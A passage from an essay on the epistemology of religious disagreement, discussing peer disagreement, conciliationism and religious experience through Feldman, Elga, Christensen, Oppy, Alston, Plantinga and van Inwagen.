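The restaurant example concerns two people who know that they are peers. King, in *Religious Skepticism and Higher-Order Evidence*, doubts that religious opponents are often peers, or often have good reason to think they are. He describes two friends who have carefully explained all their arguments about God to each other. James is studying for the Catholic priesthood, and Ashoka is training to be a Buddhist priest. They have had different spiritual experiences, rely on different teachers, and find different premises plausible. If these things are evidence,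 James and Ashoka do not have the same evidence. Even if they are not, they affect how each man responds to the arguments, and neither can easily tell which of them responds more reliably.

However, a disagreement can matter even when the two people are not exact peers. Suppose you and a friend each conduct a poll and get opposite results, and your friend's sample was slightly smaller than yours. You have some reason to prefer your own result, but, as Christensen points out, you should still become much less confident in it. King himself thinks that several kinds of higher-order evidence together may threaten religious belief even if religious opponents are hardly ever peers.

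Elga gives a deeper reason why the restaurant verdict might not carry over. He imagines two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Independence requires Ann to set aside her reasoning about abortion when she judges Beth's reliability. But even then she will think Beth is wrong about most of the connected questions, and so less likely than she is to be right about abortion. Ann therefore does not regard Beth as a peer on abortion, and the equal weight view does not require her to treat Beth as one.

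Someone might object that Ann should set aside the connected questions too, since Beth disputes her answers to all of them. Elga replies that Ann would then have set aside so much of her outlook that there would be no fact about which of them she considers the better judge. She would have no neutral ground for thinking Beth either less reliable than herself or equally reliable.

Theists and atheists can be in the same position. They may disagree about whether a mind can exist without a body, whether anyone should believe reports of miracles, and how far humans can expect to understand the reasons for suffering. Benton notes that they may even disagree about what makes someone a good judge of religious questions. Some atheists may think only skill in reasoning matters, while some religious people think nobody can learn the truth about God without a pure heart or a selfless love of others.

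Christensen is not sure that Ann would have so little to go on. She knows that Beth is intelligent and honest and has heard the main arguments, which gives her some basis for judging Beth's reliability. But he accepts that the wider a disagreement is, the less it should push people to revise their beliefs. A man in a tinfoil hat might say that nearly everyone is deluded and dispute almost everything you believe. If you could keep your beliefs only by showing, without relying on anything he disputes, that you are a better judge than he is, you would have to give up nearly all of them, because he accepts almost nothing that you could appeal to. Christensen therefore proposes that you have to revise your beliefs only to the extent that you have good reasons, independent of the dispute, to think the other person is about as reliable as you are.

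On Elga's proposal, a theist and an atheist who disagree about nearly everything relevant have less reason to move towards each other, but neither gains any reason to think they are right. Many theists and atheists also have plenty of neutral ground. Philosophers on both sides often accept the same logic and physics and much the same ethics, and can recognise good reasoning in each other's work on other subjects. Rowe and Wykstra could each see the force of some of the other's criticisms. Elga's point therefore gives less protection to people who share more with their opponents and understand them better.

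### Other differences from the restaurant

Oppy also doubts that we can draw conclusions about religion from cases like the restaurant. He points to several differences:

- **There is no track record.** The diners can check past bills with a calculator and count how often each was right. Nobody can do this for beliefs about God.
- **Nobody can list all the evidence.** The diners' evidence is printed on the bill. A person's view about God may depend on a lifetime of reading, conversation and experience, much of which they have forgotten.
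- **People already know about the disagreement.** The diner works out her share and only then hears a different answer. People who form a view about God usually know beforehand that capable people will reject it.
- **Opinions may not be independent.** The diners calculate separately, but people who share a religious or philosophical outlook have often learned it from one another or from the same sources.

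The third difference matters least. If the friend had announced her answer of $45 before the diner calculated, the diner would have had just as much reason to doubt her own $43. Someone who knows about a disagreement in advance has reason to consider it from the start, and anyone who formed a view without doing so still needs to consider it.

Without a track record, a theist has no proof that atheists are as reliable as theists, or that they are less so. The lack of one may even be a reason for both theists and atheists to be less confident. Christensen observes that disagreement is common where evidence is scarce or people are not very good at assessing it, and he counts religion among the areas where disagreement is widespread.

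The point about unlisted evidence is stronger. A person may have good evidence they can no longer describe, and may be right not to abandon a belief just because they can't give all their reasons for it. But their opponent may have forgotten good evidence too. This makes it easier to see how both could be reasonable, but it gives neither a reason to think their own forgotten evidence was better.

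### Twenty good judges

Oppy's most direct argument for standing firm concerns experts who are very reliable but not perfect. Suppose two judges are each right in 95% of cases and are never both wrong in the same case. Out of every hundred cases, they agree in ninety and are both right. In the other ten they disagree, and each is right in five.

If a judge always keeps her own opinion, she will be right in 95 out of 100 cases and wrong in 5. If she suspends judgement whenever the other judge disagrees, she will be right in 90 cases, never wrong, and have no opinion in the other 10. Oppy says the better policy depends on how much one cares about believing truths compared with avoiding errors.

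Oppy then imagines twenty such judges, each of whom gets a different 5% of cases wrong. Since 20 × 5% = 100%, each case has exactly one judge who is wrong. A judge who suspends judgement whenever anyone disagrees with her will never have an opinion. Oppy thinks she would probably do better to keep her own opinions and be right 95% of the time, so it seems experts may sometimes keep their opinions when their peers disagree.

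The table adds a policy that Oppy does not consider:

| Number of judges | Policy | Right | Wrong | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Keep your own opinion | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Two | Suspend judgement if the other disagrees | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Twenty | Keep your own opinion | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Twenty | Suspend judgement if anyone disagrees | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Twenty | Follow the majority | 100 | 0 | 0 |

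With two judges, the figure of 95 is misleading because it includes ninety cases that nobody disputes. In the ten disputed cases, a judge who keeps her opinion is right only half the time. When she learns that the other judge disagrees, her credence in her own opinion should fall to 0.5, which is too low for belief. She would do just as well by adopting the other judge's opinion or tossing a coin. If a true belief gains 1 point and a false one loses 3, keeping her opinion in the ten disputed cases loses her 10 points, while suspending judgement scores zero. Keeping her opinion is better only if a true belief gains more than a false one loses.

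Whenever one of the twenty judges is wrong, the other nineteen are right. A judge should therefore adopt the others' opinion if they all disagree with her, but she can keep her own if only one does. She will then be right every time. The equal weight view supports the same policy, because giving twenty equally reliable opinions the same weight means siding with the nineteen. Oppy's example is a good objection to suspending judgement whenever a single peer disagrees, but conciliationists do not have to do that.

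It also doesn't follow that we should settle the question of God by majority opinion. Nobody has shown that people are 95% reliable about religion, and their opinions are not independent. A persistent even split would show that they are much less reliable than that. If equally reliable judges divided evenly on every yes-or-no question of a certain kind, half of them would be wrong each time, so each would be right only half the time overall. A theist or an atheist who claims to be highly reliable on such questions has to say that the other side is less reliable, perhaps because it lacks some special insight, and so is not a peer.

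### What remains of the case for standing firm

Oppy also has a defence that does not depend on the judges. If asked why he thinks he is right and an equally capable theist is wrong, he would give only his reasons for being an atheist. He accepts that the theist may reasonably find those reasons insufficient and may have equally reasonable grounds for theism. But he denies that disagreement alone gives either of them a reason to change their mind about religion, and he thinks it would be servile to suspend judgement just because they disagree.

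This conflicts with Independence, and the diner could defend $43 in the same way. Oppy therefore needs a difference between the bill and the dispute about God that explains why only the diner has to revise their view. The most promising difference is that reasonable people may have different priors about God. If two diners apply the same rules of arithmetic to the same bill and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake. But if a theist and an atheist can reason faultlessly from different starting points to opposite conclusions, their disagreement need not mean that either has made a mistake.

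Kelly takes a similar view of small differences. If two people already recognise that their shared evidence permits both credences, it is hard to see why either should have to change theirs when they meet.

Christensen is less willing to accept both opinions. He imagines two doctors with the same evidence about a patient whose illness has only two possible explanations. One doctor gives the first explanation a credence of 0.65 and the other gives it 0.35, because one cares more about simplicity and the other about how well an explanation fits the data. If the first explanation is correct, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to recommend the treatment while admitting that her colleague's opposite opinion is just as well supported.

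He also argues that even if evidence permits a range of credences, the further apart two people are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is outside that range. A theist at 0.9 and an atheist at 0.1 can both dismiss this worry only if they have good reason to think the evidence about God permits credences as different as theirs.

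## Feldman's classroom of theists and atheists

Feldman denies that any body of evidence permits opinions as different as theism and atheism, and his students prompted him to explain why. His 2007 essay begins with "Rationality, Relativism, and Religion", an undergraduate course he had co-taught a few years earlier. Most of the students believed in God, and some, like Feldman, did not. The students argued about religion, kept their own views, and concluded that reasonable people can disagree.

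Some people avoid the conflict by saying that God's existence is "true for" theists and not for atheists. Feldman thinks this is only another way of saying that the two groups believe different things. Most of his students saw that their views contradicted each other, though they disliked having to say that their classmates were wrong. But anyone who believes that God exists must think that people who deny it are mistaken. A tolerant student can say at most that the others are mistaken but still reasonable.

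### Why the tolerant attitude is unstable

Imagine two of the students, Nora, who is a theist, and Ben, who is an atheist. They consider each other peers, and by the end of the course they have explained all their reasons to each other. They now disagree about two claims:

- God exists.
- The evidence that Nora and Ben share supports the claim that God exists.

Nora accepts both claims and Ben denies both. If Nora says that Ben's atheism is reasonable, she grants that his evidence supports atheism. But she has the same evidence, so she has to take that support into account when forming her own beliefs. If the uniqueness thesis is true, the evidence justifies at most one attitude, so she cannot reply that it supports both views equally well.

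Ben's opinion also gives Nora a reason to doubt her assessment of the evidence. If she suspends judgement about whether the evidence supports God's existence, it is hard to see how she could still be justified in believing that God exists. Feldman admits that this result is puzzling. Nora and Ben may both have held their beliefs reasonably before the course began, but an open and honest discussion has made that impossible.

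Perhaps they disagree because Nora starts from a religious outlook and Ben from a scientific one. Feldman replies that once they know about each other's starting points, they can ask which is better. If Nora has a reason to prefer hers, she can give it to Ben, and it becomes part of their shared evidence. If she has none, she is in the same position as the traveller at the unmarked fork.

Another possibility is that both are reasonable but neither can see that the other is. Nora might think that Ben is blind about religion, and Ben might think that Nora's upbringing or psychological needs have blinded her. An onlooker could say that each is justified in believing that the other is unjustified. Feldman answers that a claim about who is blind needs evidence like any other. If Nora and Ben have such evidence, they can discuss it and should agree about which of them to trust. If they have none,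 neither has any basis for preferring their own view.

This reply assumes that they could agree on what makes someone a good judge, but theists and atheists often disagree about that. Even if Nora values selfless love and Ben values philosophical skill, they could have reason to trust each other if Ben is as loving as the theists Nora knows and Nora is as skilled as Ben's fellow atheists. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement*, the philosopher John Pittard doubts this will happen often. Purity of heart is hard to detect in other people. Some Buddhists think people need to meditate to appreciate that there is no self, but few people meditate for years unless Buddhism already attracts them.

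Lackey objects that a sexist could dismiss a woman's opinion in the same way, by holding a theory that women are poor judges. Religious believers will say, perhaps rightly, that their theories are more reasonable than the sexist's. But they then need some support for those theories, and Feldman can ask what it is.

### The hard line and suspended judgement

Feldman thinks there are only two options left. One, which he calls the hard line, is that the shared evidence supports one side, and only the people on that side are reasonable. He takes this view of astrology. If two people examine the evidence and one concludes that the stars explain our personalities, that person has made a mistake, and the other does not need to change their view.

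The second option is for both sides to suspend judgement. Feldman thinks this is right for at least some hard questions, where the evidence may be modest to begin with. Nora's reflections may give her some support for theism, but Ben's contrary opinion offsets it. Feldman admits he cannot say exactly how such questions differ from astrology.

Feldman does not say which option applies to God's existence. His argument concerns what peers may believe after sharing their evidence. He does not assess the evidence about God, so it might still clearly favour one side. However, he finds the hard line implausible when intelligent, informed and thoughtful people disagree, and his own class seems to fit that description.

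In *Agreeing to Disagree*, an interview with McGarvey (2011), Feldman said that where several views all seem reasonable, the only reasonable response is to suspend judgement. So if Nora sincerely calls Ben's atheism reasonable, she should become an agnostic. This doesn't reward intolerance, because a student who thinks all atheists are fools needs good evidence that they are before she can reasonably remain a theist on those grounds, and a term spent with Ben would be evidence against it.

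The argument also threatens Feldman's own atheism. He calls himself a "relatively complacent atheist", whose views did not change when he studied the arguments about God. He thinks that to defend his atheism he would need a justified explanation of why so many people believe in God if there is no God. He is inclined to attribute religion to some psychological need, but he concedes that this is highly speculative and that he cannot be confident of it. He therefore seems to lack the justified explanation he says he needs, though he stops short of giving up his atheism.

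A theist has a similar problem. The apostle Paul wrote that the wicked "suppress the truth" about God, which would explain why some people do not believe. But Nora would need evidence that this is true of Ben, and his atheism alone is not enough.

### Do starting points need reasons?

Silva replies to Feldman that the evidence about religion does not settle which side is right. For example, a man called John might lose more than 90% of his sight to a progressive disease, then wake up one morning completely cured. A theist may see this as God's work, and an atheist may attribute it to luck or medical treatment. Silva thinks John's recovery supports neither view more than the other and concludes that both people may keep their beliefs. But evenly balanced evidence seems to be a reason to suspend judgement, as it was for the detective with two equally likely suspects.

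Holley (2013), in *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality*, has a stronger reply. He argues that people with different starting points will typically disagree about what the evidence is as well as how to weigh it, so Feldman's idea of completely shared evidence is unrealistic. John's recovery can illustrate this. If you already think God sometimes heals people, the recovery may be evidence of God's activity. If you assume every recovery has a natural cause, it is only evidence that doctors do not fully understand the disease.

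Holley accuses Feldman of an "illicit assimilation" of disputes like this to ordinary ones. Two detectives who disagree about whether embezzlers are likely to commit murder can check criminal records, because they agree about what such records show. Nora and Ben may have no such shared background for comparing their starting points.

Feldman could accept this and still recommend suspending judgement. If there is no common way to compare the two outlooks, neither Nora nor Ben can give the other a reason to prefer one. Holley's reply therefore succeeds only if a person can reasonably hold a starting point without having a reason for it that the other side would recognise.

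Several philosophers think that some starting points must be like this. Any reason Ben gives for his scientific outlook will rely on some standard, such as a preference for simpler theories, and Nora can ask for a reason to accept that standard. Neither of them can go on answering such questions forever. Adams (1994), in *Religious Disagreements and Doxastic Practices*, agrees with the philosopher William Alston that we can be rational only by using ways of forming and assessing beliefs that we learn from other people. Adams adds that no single criterion lies behind all these practices.

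Jerome Gellman applies a similar idea to religion. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks belief in God is among many believers' "rock bottom" beliefs, which they use to judge other claims. It may matter more to their outlook than any philosophical rule about disagreement. If such a rule conflicts with their belief in God, Gellman thinks it would be irrational for them to give up the belief. Plantinga also holds that most theists do not infer God's existence from anything else. A view of mountains may prompt them to believe that God made the world, but they do not use the view as a premise. He compares this to our belief that other people have minds, which we hold whether or not we know a good argument for it.

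These replies give theists a good answer to the complaint that they can't justify everything they believe, since nobody can. But a belief that needs no argument at first may need one once someone challenges it. Suppose you and a friend look into an open garage, and you see a car but your friend sees an empty space. You didn't infer that there was a car, but you should now be much less sure of it.

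Theists also disagree about whether belief in God is a starting point. Swinburne holds that it should depend on evidence, which theists and atheists should assess by the same standards of simplicity and prediction. If he is right, at least one side has probably applied those standards badly, and the dispute is more like the one over the restaurant bill.

### Would the same demand undermine perception?

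If people need a neutral reason for every disputed starting point, they may have to give up far more than religion. Suppose a capable philosopher sincerely doubts that our senses are reliable. You cannot reply that your eyes have usually been right, because you used your senses to find that out. The same difficulty affects induction, which is reasoning from what we have observed to what we have not. Its past success gives a reason to expect future success only to someone who already trusts it.

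Feldman could point out that his argument concerns actual disagreements between peers, and that hardly anyone sincerely distrusts perception or induction. This reply would protect our trust in both only while sceptics remained rare, and it is hard to believe that we should stop trusting our eyes if many philosophers became sceptics.

The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg separates perception from religion differently. To avoid complete scepticism, he allows us to trust ways of forming beliefs that are nearly universal and unavoidable, such as perception, memory and inference, but he requires independent support for any others. He thinks that religious ways of forming beliefs are neither universal nor unavoidable, and that nobody can give them such support at present, so he concludes that we should be religious sceptics.

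Alston saw no reason to expect everyone to share every trustworthy way of forming beliefs. An example adapted from Plantinga strengthens Alston's objection. In it, someone in colonial America feels strongly that slavery is abhorrent, though most people around her disagree and she could resist the feeling. She may be unable to show, without relying on disputed moral views, that her judgement is better than theirs. Schellenberg's test seems to require her to give up her belief, yet she seems entitled to keep it.

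The test is also awkward for atheists, because Ben's judgement that naturalism is the better theory is neither universal nor unavoidable. Philip Kitcher has tried to show that disagreement undermines religious belief but not secular atheism. He argues that believers typically trust communities that claim to pass on the insights of prophets and mystics, and that different communities teach incompatible things. But a reflective believer may have weighed arguments, science and the claims of other religions, much as Kitcher has. If this method is unreliable because it leads people to opposite conclusions, it is unreliable for Kitcher too.

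Christensen's proposal handles these cases better, because it requires us to revise our beliefs only if we have good independent reasons to trust the person who disagrees. We have no such reasons to trust a sceptic who doubts all our ways of learning about people. But Nora has some reason to trust Ben, because she has heard him reason well on other subjects all term. She can therefore keep trusting her eyes and still feel some pressure to revise her theism. How much pressure depends on whether she has good grounds for thinking that skill in reasoning is not enough to judge questions about God.

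### A rule that applies to itself

Feldman's advice faces another problem, because capable philosophers disagree about it. Weatherson, who rejects the equal weight view, noticed that some of his equally talented and informed friends accept it and others do not. Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, sets out the resulting objection in three steps:

1. If people who recognise each other as peers disagree about a claim, they should suspend judgement about it.
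2. People who recognise each other as peers disagree about step 1.
3. So they should suspend judgement about step 1.

If the argument is sound, Feldman cannot reasonably believe the rule he wants his students to follow. The rule in step 1 might still be true, even if nobody can currently justify believing it.

Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, thinks such a rule can even give incoherent advice. He compares it to a consumer magazine that rates both toasters and consumer magazines. If the magazine recommends one toaster but also recommends following a rival magazine that favors another, readers cannot follow both pieces of advice. Similarly, under such a rule, Nora might have to give way to Ben about God and also to philosophers who say she should stand firm.

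Elga's solution is to exempt a rule about disagreement from disagreements about itself, just as a magazine has to rate itself first for its other recommendations to be consistent. He denies that this is arbitrary, since he thinks any fundamental rule needs the same exemption. Blessenohl argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that it is. The exemption removes the inconsistency, but a bad magazine could also rate itself first, so the case for following the rule has to come from elsewhere, such as the restaurant bill example.

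Matheson (2015), in *Epistemic Norms and Self-Defeat*, instead changes the rule so that a peer's disagreement gives you a reason to be less confident, but your other evidence can cancel that reason even if it does not show that your peer is wrong or untrustworthy. For example, if Nora had strong enough evidence that she need not give way to peers, it might cancel the reason that Ben's disagreement gives her. Her belief should depend on all her evidence together, so she does not receive conflicting instructions. However, Feldman could no longer tell her to suspend judgement just because she and Ben are peers who disagree.

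Other defenders accept that they cannot justifiably believe the rule now, but hope that philosophers will come to agree about it. Dixon thinks this is very unlikely, because philosophers rarely agree on important questions. He also argues that any defence of the rule will almost certainly contain a premise that some peers reject, in which case anyone who follows the rule must suspend judgement about the defence too. For instance, Christensen once replied that the objection would count against many other plausible principles, but he later rejected this reply. Dixon concludes that we should abandon the rule.

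Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, responds that Dixon has chosen too narrow a version. It is unclear what Step 1 requires when one person believes something and the other has already suspended judgement. Two scientists disagree in this way if one thinks a treatment has no effect and the other thinks there is not yet enough evidence to say. Justin therefore prefers a version about credences, under which a theist at 0.9 and an agnostic at 0.5 can both move to 0.7.

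Credences also make the objection less dramatic. Suppose that Nora has a credence of 0.9 in God and Ben has 0.1. The equal weight view would move her to 0.5, and a steadfast view would let her stay at 0.9. If philosophers' disagreements leave her with a credence of 0.5 in each view, a natural compromise would be

(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.7

She would still think that God probably exists, but she might no longer be confident enough to believe it. But philosophers will dispute this compromise too. Dixon mentions the worry that repeated disagreements could stop a conciliationist's credence in conciliationism from ever settling, or even drive it down to 0.

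The objection is a serious problem for a universal rule, but it gives Nora no new evidence for theism and Ben none for atheism. It also does not answer part of Feldman's challenge. Nora regards Ben as equally capable, so she still has to consider why he, and not she, should be the one who has misjudged the evidence, and her doubts about a general theory of disagreement do not give her a reason.

### Defending a view without believing it

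Feldman does not want his students to stop arguing. He suggests that the search for truth may go best if people defend whatever seems true to them, even if they are not justified in believing it.

Will Fleisher has recently developed a similar idea, which Dixon discusses. Scientists often work on new theories that are too uncertain to believe, and science would suffer if they dropped every theory their colleagues disputed. Fleisher thinks they can *endorse* a theory without believing it, which means committing to develop and defend it while they investigate. They may endorse a theory they consider unlikely, but not one they know to be false. A philosopher could likewise spend years defending the fine-tuning argument, or Rowe's argument from suffering, while remaining agnostic about God.

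Dixon replies that endorsement cannot rescue conciliationism, because philosophers also disagree about whether endorsement is the right attitude. Lara Buchak and Elizabeth Jackson argue that people can go on *believing* a disputed view while lowering their credence in it. In Jackson's example, a reliable witness says that a bus from the Blue Bus company hit a pedestrian, but you then learn that only 5% of the buses in the area belong to that company. Suppose the witness correctly identifies a Blue Bus 80% of the time and mistakes another company's bus for one 20% of the time. Out of a hundred accidents, the witness would correctly blame Blue Bus in 4 and wrongly blame it in 19, so your credence that the witness is right should be 4/23, or about 0.17. Jackson thinks it may still be rational to believe the witness.

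If Jackson is right, Nora could lower her credence in response to Ben and remain a theist. But anyone who thinks belief requires a credence above one half will deny that this is reasonable. They might say that Nora is still loyal to theism but no longer has grounds for believing it.

People also have to decide how to live. Alston thought that religious faith does not require belief, and that someone can *accept* that God exists by choosing to rely on that claim when making decisions, without judging it more likely than not. One agnostic could pray and join a church on this basis, and another could just as well choose a secular life. Holley goes further, arguing that even if Feldman is right about the evidence, it does not follow that we should actually suspend judgement. Living a religious life tends to produce religious beliefs, and someone who tried hard to avoid forming them might be unable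 to take part fully. If such a life is valuable, it may be sensible to live it and let the beliefs form.

This defence depends on the claim that a religious life is valuable. Some critics dispute that too, arguing that religious belief harms believers or society. If Ben's disagreement should make Nora doubt that God exists, the critics' disagreement may make her doubt that she would be better off living as if God did. But she has to live one way or the other while she is in doubt, just as the traveller has to take one of the two roads.

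## Religious experience: evidence that cannot be shared

Feldman's classroom argument assumes that Nora and Ben can tell each other all their reasons. People can set out an argument in full, but many believers also rely on experiences they find hard to put into words. If these experiences are evidence, two people who have discussed everything they can may still have different evidence. Their opposite beliefs could then both be reasonable, even if the uniqueness thesis is true.

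### Peter and Ada

In *Why do atheists think Christians believe unreasonably, if they don't?*, the atheist philosopher Stephen Law imagines a long discussion between Peter, an educated and intelligent Christian, and Ada, an equally educated and intelligent atheist. Peter believes that God exists and that Jesus rose from the dead. He thinks the public evidence makes these beliefs reasonable, and that his religious experiences would do so even without it. Ada hears all his arguments and his account of the experiences, and concludes that he believes unreasonably.

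Peter need not say the same about her. As Law points out, a Christian could think Ada is reasonable to reject Christianity because she has never had such experiences.

Suppose, for illustration, that the public evidence makes the odds of God's existence 1 to 4, so that anyone with only that evidence should have a credence of 0.2. Peter then has an experience that is 16 times as likely if God exists as if not. By Bayes' rule, his odds rise to 16 to 4, a credence of 0.8, while Ada stays at 0.2. Both have responded correctly to their evidence, and they reach opposite conclusions even though they started with the same priors.

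Some religious experiences provide evidence that other people can use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prays for a car and receives one the next day from a stranger who felt moved to give hers away. Anyone who believed the story could take it into account. But when someone in despair prays and feels a profound peace, the peace may seem to come from God because of qualities that no description conveys.

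### The dean at the window

Feldman doubts that private evidence can keep both sides reasonable once they have talked. He imagines two colleagues looking out at a university quad. They know each other to be honest and believe their eyesight is equally good. One seems to see the dean in the middle of it, and the other seems to see nobody. Until they speak, each has a reasonable belief. Afterwards, both should suspend judgement, because one of them is seeing things or missing something, and neither can tell which.

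Neither colleague can have the other's visual experience, but each knows that the other has had one and that such experiences are normally good evidence. Feldman's principle is that "evidence of evidence is evidence", and he also applies it to a case with two suspects, Lefty and Righty. If one detective has only the evidence against Lefty and learns that a colleague has equally good evidence against Righty, she should stop believing that Lefty did it, even if she never sees her colleague's evidence.

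The same principle threatens the reconciliation of Peter and Ada. If Ada trusts Peter's report and agrees that his experience is 16 times as likely if God exists, she should multiply her odds by 16 and move to a credence of 0.8 as well. If she thinks it is only twice as likely, she should move to odds of 1 to 2, or a credence of about 0.33. Peter then has to consider why her estimate is so much lower than his. Either way, they can discuss how the experience bears on God's existence even though it remains private to Peter.

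Feldman says the same about insight, such as a strong sense that the arguments on balance favour one's own side. He mocks the person who would go on believing "because, gosh darn it, my insight supports P". If both people have such a sense, neither can rely on it just because it is theirs.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen has more sympathy for such a person. If someone meets people who value cruelty, thinks hard about their outlook, and still finds it self-evident that cruelty is wrong, Rosen thinks that is a good reason to keep the belief. Feldman agrees that we need not give up the belief, but for a different reason. He expects that a full discussion would reveal enough oddities in the other person's beliefs to make their whole outlook suspect, whereas Peter has no such reason to dismiss Ada.

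In some cases, though, private evidence can still support reasonable disagreement after people discuss it. In an example of Plantinga's, a man's colleagues have strong evidence that he stole a letter, including a motive and a reliable witness, but he clearly remembers spending the afternoon alone in the woods. He can reasonably believe he is innocent while they reasonably believe he is guilty. Telling them about the memory changes little, because a thief would tell the same story. Peter and Ada's case is different because Ada does not suspect Peter of lying. They also disagree about whether experiences of God are usually accurate, whereas the man and his colleagues agree that clear memories are.

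The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another way a report could fall short of the experience. People use phrases like "utterly profound" for experiences of very different strength, and nobody has a scale for comparing them. Suppose Peter can easily imagine someone using his words about a weaker experience, but cannot easily imagine a stronger one than his own. He might then reasonably think his experience is better evidence than other people's. This is a gap in Feldman's argument, because a report can be weaker evidence than the experience itself. But anyone overwhelmed by an experience will find it hard to imagine a stronger one, so Peter should expect believers in other religions to reason the same way.

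### Alston: a practice like perception

As King notes, philosophers began to study disagreement in general only after a debate about religion in the 1980s and 1990s, in which Alston, Plantinga and van Inwagen took part. Each defended relying on something that other people may lack.

Alston's *Perceiving God* (1991) compares experience of God with sense perception. People form beliefs about their surroundings from what they see and hear, and can correct these beliefs, for example by looking again or asking someone else. Nobody can show that the senses are reliable without relying on them, so Alston concluded that it is reasonable to trust a well-established practice of forming beliefs unless there is good reason to think it unreliable. He argued that Christians have an established practice of forming beliefs about God from experiences in which God seems to comfort, forgive or guide them. They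 also have ways of correcting these beliefs, such as rejecting a supposed message from God if it conflicts with scripture or makes its recipient proud and cruel.

These checks are weaker than those for perception. The two colleagues at the window can walk out to the quad or telephone the dean, but Ada cannot go and look at what Peter experienced. Alston replied that it is unfair to demand that every practice work like perception, since God would not appear on request. That explains why a reliable religious practice might lack such checks, but people without them are still less likely to discover their mistakes.

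Schellenberg would not initially trust religious experience, because it is neither universal nor unavoidable. Pittard objects that this policy is concerned only with avoiding error, not with gaining truth. In *Religious Disagreement, Mystical Experience, and Doxastic Minimalism*, Lougheed (2021) defends Schellenberg, arguing that his policy balances the two aims well.

Alston thought other religions posed the most serious difficulty. Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists also have established practices, and these lead to conflicting beliefs. He imagined that some cultures saw the physical world as separate objects, while others saw it as a continuous medium that is denser in some places than in others. If each way of seeing worked equally well and no neutral test could decide between them, he thought people could reasonably keep to their own. He granted that religious diversity should still make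 Christians less confident.

If Alston is right, Peter's experiences support his belief whether or not God exists, just as a vivid illusion can support a false belief about the quad. Alston's defence therefore bears on whether Peter's belief is reasonable in the evidential sense. But the defence supports a Muslim's or a Buddhist's beliefs in the same way, and Feldman would say that we should suspend judgement because there is no neutral test.

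### Plantinga: reasonable if true

Plantinga thinks theists need not infer God's existence from anything else, and he calls their belief *properly basic*. He suggests that God has given people a *sensus divinitatis*, a sense of God that produces this belief in suitable circumstances. Law quotes him as saying that someone who has a rich spiritual life and seems to feel God's love and presence is "clearly perfectly sensible" to believe in God unless they have a powerful reason not to.

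Plantinga also makes a more ambitious claim about *warrant*, his word for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. Roughly, a belief has warrant if a properly working faculty that aims at truth produced it in the right circumstances. Plantinga argues that if God exists, God probably wanted people to know about him and gave them a way to do so, which means belief in God probably has warrant. If God does not exist, the belief probably lacks it. He concludes that critics cannot show that belief in God lacks warrant while staying neutral about whether God exists.

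This gives Peter a good answer to a critic who says, "I don't know whether God exists, but you certainly can't know that he does." But it gives neither Peter nor Ada a reason to think God exists, because it is only a claim about what would follow if he did. It also concerns knowledge rather than reasonableness. A false belief can be reasonable, so we cannot find out whether Peter's evidence is adequate by asking whether God gave him a special faculty.

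Other believers can copy the argument. Law, in *Why do religious believers and non-believers see one another as irrational?*, imagines Sally, who believes that disembodied spirit guides communicate with her. She could say that if such guides exist, they probably gave her a sense for detecting them, so her belief probably has warrant. An atheist cannot copy the argument as easily, because nothing in naturalism suggests that people have a sense for detecting that there is no God.

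Plantinga explains Ada's lack of belief by saying that sin has damaged her sense of God. Law answers that Ada seems at least as virtuous as Peter. The sinfulness of the world around her might stop her sense of God from working, but Peter lives in the same world and his apparently works. His virtuous Muslim colleague lives in that world too, and sits next to him in the library reading the same Gospel passages, but doesn't find them true. If the sin in question is simply not believing in God, the explanation is circular. Law adds that a damaged sense of God would at most explain why Ada is not a believer, not why she understands Plantinga's account and still thinks Peter unreasonable.

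Disagreement can still threaten a basic belief, as it did with the car in the garage, though it hardly threatens belief in simple arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a belief produced by a sense of God may be more like the belief about the car, because it too depends on the output of a faculty.

### Van Inwagen: insight and the double standard

Van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. David Lewis, whom he considered a philosopher of formidable ability, disagreed, though he knew every argument van Inwagen could offer. In his 1996 essay *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, van Inwagen asks how he can still be justified in his belief. His best guess is that he has some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked, and that he cannot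 communicate it, since he tried and Lewis understood everything he said.

He then accuses critics of religion of a double standard. They quote Clifford's rule against believing on insufficient evidence, but in van Inwagen's experience they apply it only to religion. Equally capable people also disagree about capital punishment, military strength and whether the Neanderthals were an evolutionary dead end, yet few conclude that everyone should be agnostic about them.

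A critic might answer that political and philosophical beliefs have better evidence. Van Inwagen replies with a dilemma about what counts as evidence:

- If evidence has to be public, like photographs, measurements and written arguments, it does not seem strong enough to justify most philosophical and political beliefs. If it were, well-informed people would agree about them much more than they do.
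- If evidence can include insight that people cannot communicate, it may justify some of these beliefs. But then critics cannot be confident that no religious believer has such insight.

This is a strong argument against anyone who holds firm opinions on disputed political questions but condemns Peter merely for disagreeing with people as capable as himself. It does not show that Peter is justified, and van Inwagen says explicitly that he has not argued that any religious belief is. He also sets aside the objection that, given suffering, belief in a loving God goes against the evidence. Ada can accept everything he says and reply that her complaint is about the evidence, not the disagreement.

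Feldman avoids the charge of a double standard because he applies his rule to himself and accepts that many of his own deeply held convictions may be unjustified. Van Inwagen finds such widespread scepticism unacceptable. He is confident that there must be some way to avoid it, but much less confident that insight is the right one.

Anyone can claim insight, including Lewis and Ada. Van Inwagen does not expect insight to justify both sides of every dispute. He asks whether anyone thinks Carnap and Heidegger were both justified in their philosophical beliefs (Carnap thought Heidegger's metaphysics was meaningless). If insight means actually seeing that something is true, Peter and Ada cannot both have insight into whether God exists. Insight might justify one of them, but the other would only seem to have the same justification.

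### Why Ada is still not persuaded

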